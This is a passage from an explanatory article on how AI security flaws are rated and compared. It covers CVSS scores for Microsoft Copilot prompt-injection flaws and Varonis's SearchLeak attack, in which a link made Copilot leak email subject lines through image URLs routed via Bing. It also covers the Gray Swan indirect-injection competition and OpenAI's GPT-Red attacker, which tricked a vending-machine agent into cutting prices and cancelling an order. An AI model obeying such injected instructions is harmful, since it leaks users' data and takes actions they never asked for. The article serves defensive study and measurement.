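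The 8.8 severity score was Microsoft's own, and Microsoft may know of effects that it hasn't published, especially as it credits two other people besides Varonis's researcher. No independent score was available in early September, when OpenCVE's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) showed the flaw still awaiting analysis by the National Vulnerability Database, which the American standards body NIST maintains.

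Microsoft also published a "temporal" score of 7.7, which is lower because a fix existed and Microsoft considered the exploit code unproven.

Neither score measures how often the attack works. The complexity rating comes closest, since Low is supposed to mean that an attacker can expect repeated success, but it has only two values. An injection that the model follows nine times in ten and one that it follows four times in ten could get the same score. The base score also leaves out how many people use the product and what they have connected to it. Someone who had never connected a mailbox to Copilot had much less to lose from the same link.

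### SearchLeak as critical, 6.5 and "10/10"

A flaw that Varonis reported two months before the Copilot case shows how far apart severity ratings can be. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A link carried a prompt that told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the web address of an image. Microsoft's software turned such output into harmless text only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still arriving.

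The page accepted images only from approved sites, including Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from whatever address it receives. Bing therefore passed the request, with the stolen subject line in it, on to the attacker's server. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, so even this little text could help an attacker take over an account.

Readers of the news that June could have found four different ratings:

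| Who rated it | Rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, on its own severity scale | Critical |
| Microsoft, using CVSS | 6.5, medium |
| The National Vulnerability Database, using CVSS | 7.5, high |
| TechRadar, attributing the rating to Microsoft | "10/10 critical" |

The first two come from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Critical is the highest of the four ratings on Microsoft's own scale, and Microsoft doesn't calculate it from the CVSS score, so the two don't contradict each other.

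Press reports disagreed about the database's score for the third. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) gives it as 7.5, while The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives it as 6.5, the same as Microsoft's. The change history in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) supports the higher score. It records Microsoft's ratings on 4 June and a second set on 8 June, which differs only in rating the attack as needing no action from the user. That difference raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. The Next Web may have looked at Microsoft's ratings, which stayed in the record beside the new ones.

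Microsoft's 6.5 is the better of the two scores because the victim did have to click. The public description doesn't mention a click, so an analyst working only from that description could easily have missed it.

No record contains a score of 10. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* says that Microsoft gave the flaw its maximum rating, "10/10 critical". Varonis had correctly written that Microsoft gave it a "max severity rating of critical". Someone probably converted "critical", the highest severity label, into 10, the highest numerical score. The scoring formula also rules out a 10, because Microsoft and the database both rated the flaw as confined to the vulnerable component, and such flaws can score at most 9.8.

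CVSS scores aren't much better for ranking the two Copilot flaws. Microsoft rated the flaws the same except on integrity and availability. Those two differences put the consumer flaw at 8.8 and the flaw that could reach a company's email and shared files at 6.5. An administrator who dealt with flaws in order of score would follow a questionable order based on two ratings that Microsoft hasn't explained.

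Disagreement over individual ratings is fairly common. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026) compares NIST's and Microsoft's ratings for 40 flaws, with eight ratings per flaw. The two organisations agreed on 252 of the 320 ratings, or 78.8%.

Other measures are meant to cover what CVSS omits. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives a 0.5% estimated probability that SearchLeak will show signs of exploitation in the next 30 days, and lists none so far. But Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers, so the low estimate is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw was before the fix.

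### Scales made for AI

Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems is more specific than CVSS. It rates an injection that steals another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and as Important if the victim has to click at least once. Both Copilot flaws needed a click, yet Microsoft labelled both Critical. Microsoft treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It also has a separate classification for online services, which may have led to the higher label. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether an attack needed a click.

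The proposed *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* would combine three groups of ratings into one score. In one version, conventional ratings count for 25% of the score, AI-specific ratings for 45% and impact for 30%. Those weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and different weights could rank the same flaws differently. A single score can also hide that a tester never measured how often the attack works.

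Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI weakness that nobody can fully fix as a type of weakness, and each working attack as a separate flaw. Security catalogues already distinguish a type, such as command injection, from each flaw of that type in a particular product. The change needs no new formula, and a maker could then close one flaw without claiming to have solved the general problem. Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, is a similar case from ordinary computing. It has no general cure, and manufacturers block the known attacks while making new ones harder.

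### When two success rates can be compared

A severity rating applies to one flaw in one product. A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but it can't show how common such flaws are or which of two products is safer.

Counting CVE numbers doesn't show how severe or general a product's flaws are either. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers and never does for jailbreaks, whereas Microsoft has assigned them to several flaws in its hosted Copilot products. Copilot may therefore have a longer list of CVEs only because Microsoft publishes more.

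*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that even attack success rates, which look more suitable, often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It starts with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. We can call the new drug better only if the result also applies to other patients and three-year survival is a good measure of "better". Nobody would accept the comparison if the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate.

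If one assistant resists 65% of attacks and another resists 40%, the two rates may not be comparable. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what the tester counts as success, which harmful requests the tester draws from, and what the attacker can do (how many tries, for example, or whether the attacker can practise on another model first). The rates are comparable when these choices match closely enough and each test measures its probability accurately. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct for differences in these choices.

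In the paper, the researchers also tested 100 harmful requests at different model temperatures. The average success rate for single attempts hardly changed except at the highest settings. But the success rates of individual requests became much more varied, so the model could respond very differently to a persistent attacker at two settings with the same average.

### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

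A public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, comes closer to a fair comparison than any of the five cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that, over two weeks, participants hid instructions in material that 13 models from nine companies would read, trying to make the models carry out harmful actions. The 37 target actions were spread across agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

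The organisers gave the models random names, different for each participant, and listed them alphabetically by those names. The first model listed was the default, so a company's reputation couldn't affect which model people attacked first. The organisers also removed duplicate attacks on the same model and target.

That left 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people. The success rate is 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. Both rates are correct, but anyone who compared one competition's rate per chat with another's rate per submission would find a fourfold difference that had nothing to do with the models.

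CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, helped analyse the data from a red-teaming competition on AI agents. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare.

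Given that last result, if a report shows an attack working on one assistant that is known to be hard to fool, other makers have good reason to try it on their own. They can learn much less from an attack on an easy target.

The comparison still has limitations. The organisers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer, but left it on for three (Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5), so a difference between one of these and another model could come from the reasoning. Participants also got immediate feedback, so they could switch to whichever anonymous model seemed vulnerable. The ranking may not hold for products built on these models, because the software around a model can change its behaviour as much as it did in the coding-agent tests.

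All 13 models are also out of date now, but the competition has continued. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026. Gray Swan has since added a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should address the difference between models and products.

### An attacker that OpenAI trained

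Human attackers are slow and expensive, and a competition can test only a limited number of models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an automated alternative, a model trained to find prompt injections. During training, GPT-Red attacked a group of other models in simulated tasks. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still completed the task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

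OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 in its own copy of a public prompt-injection arena, using scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red broke the model in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The gap is large enough to show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. But a scenario counts as broken after one success, so the result depends on how many tries each side made, which the announcement doesn't give. It's therefore unclear whether GPT-Red writes better attacks or just more of them.

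GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It practised on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent called, then used its attacks on the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The gym case also ended with a stranger's cancelled order, but here the attacker set that goal in advance and the developer could check the result.

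OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. It reports that the version called Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Putting that beside the 84% would suggest an almost complete cure, but the two figures measure different things:

| | GPT-5.1 result | GPT-5.6 Sol result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 84% | 0.05% |
| Unit | Scenarios broken at least once | Individual attempts |
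| Attack | Indirect injections | Direct injections |
| Had the model trained against GPT-Red? | No | Yes |

A success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

A better comparison uses the same kind of attack on both models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a technique that disguises an instruction as the target model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this improvement didn't come from refusing more legitimate requests. The comparison doesn't show how Sol would do against an attacker it hadn't trained with. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to test how other companies' models compare, because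 OpenAI keeps it private to prevent criminals from using it.

### Who gains from a high or a low rating

Security firms sell protection against the kinds of flaws they publish. Varonis says in its SearchLeak headline that it turned Copilot into a "weapon". The report mentions Microsoft's Critical label but not the 6.5 severity score, and it ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Varonis also decides which products to test and which results to write up. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, so none of this casts doubt on it, but it does affect how alarming the report sounds.

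Makers benefit from rating flaws as minor and defining them narrowly, because this reduces the bounties they pay and the number of flaws on record. Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents in their sample involved harmful content, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical flaws. The companies' definitions therefore leave out much of what people complain about. Makers also have most of the evidence. Microsoft asks anyone reporting a Copilot flaw for the conversation's ID, which presumably lets it look up its own record, while the tester has only screenshots.

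The institutions involved in the Gray Swan competition also had interests in its results. AI companies helped sponsor it, and CAISI, which recommends such competitions, helped analyse it. The finding that every model failed is more credible because the sponsors would have preferred a different result. However, CAISI's summary does not name the models that did best or worst, which a buyer would most want to know.

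One argument for giving outside findings a lot of weight is that outsiders keep finding flaws that makers have missed. Microsoft learned in August 2025 that a link could run a prompt in consumer Copilot. When Varonis tried the same kind of link on the enterprise product, it worked there too. Another argument is that an attack works regardless of its builder's motives. A link that sends an email's subject line to a stranger's server does so even if its builder sells security software.

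There is a case for giving firms' published findings little weight as evidence of anything beyond the flaw's existence. Firms publish successes, seldom report how many products or attempts came before, and get more publicity from flaws in well-known products. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spends 300 hours on one assistant and finds three flaws, then spends 50 hours on another and finds none. If flaws were equally easy to find in both, the second search would still find nothing about 61% of the time. A newspaper would therefore have little basis for calling the second assistant safer, since the difference could be due to the shorter search.

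Both arguments are sound, because they apply to different claims. One report is enough reason to take a demonstrated flaw seriously. A claim that one product is worse than another, or that a method works on "any agentic platform", needs the missing counts, which security firms could supply by publishing their hours and failures alongside their successes. Makers could supply even more, because they know how many reports they receive, how many they reject as hallucination or as impossible to reproduce, and how many of those they later reopen, as OpenAI did with Uzonyi's.
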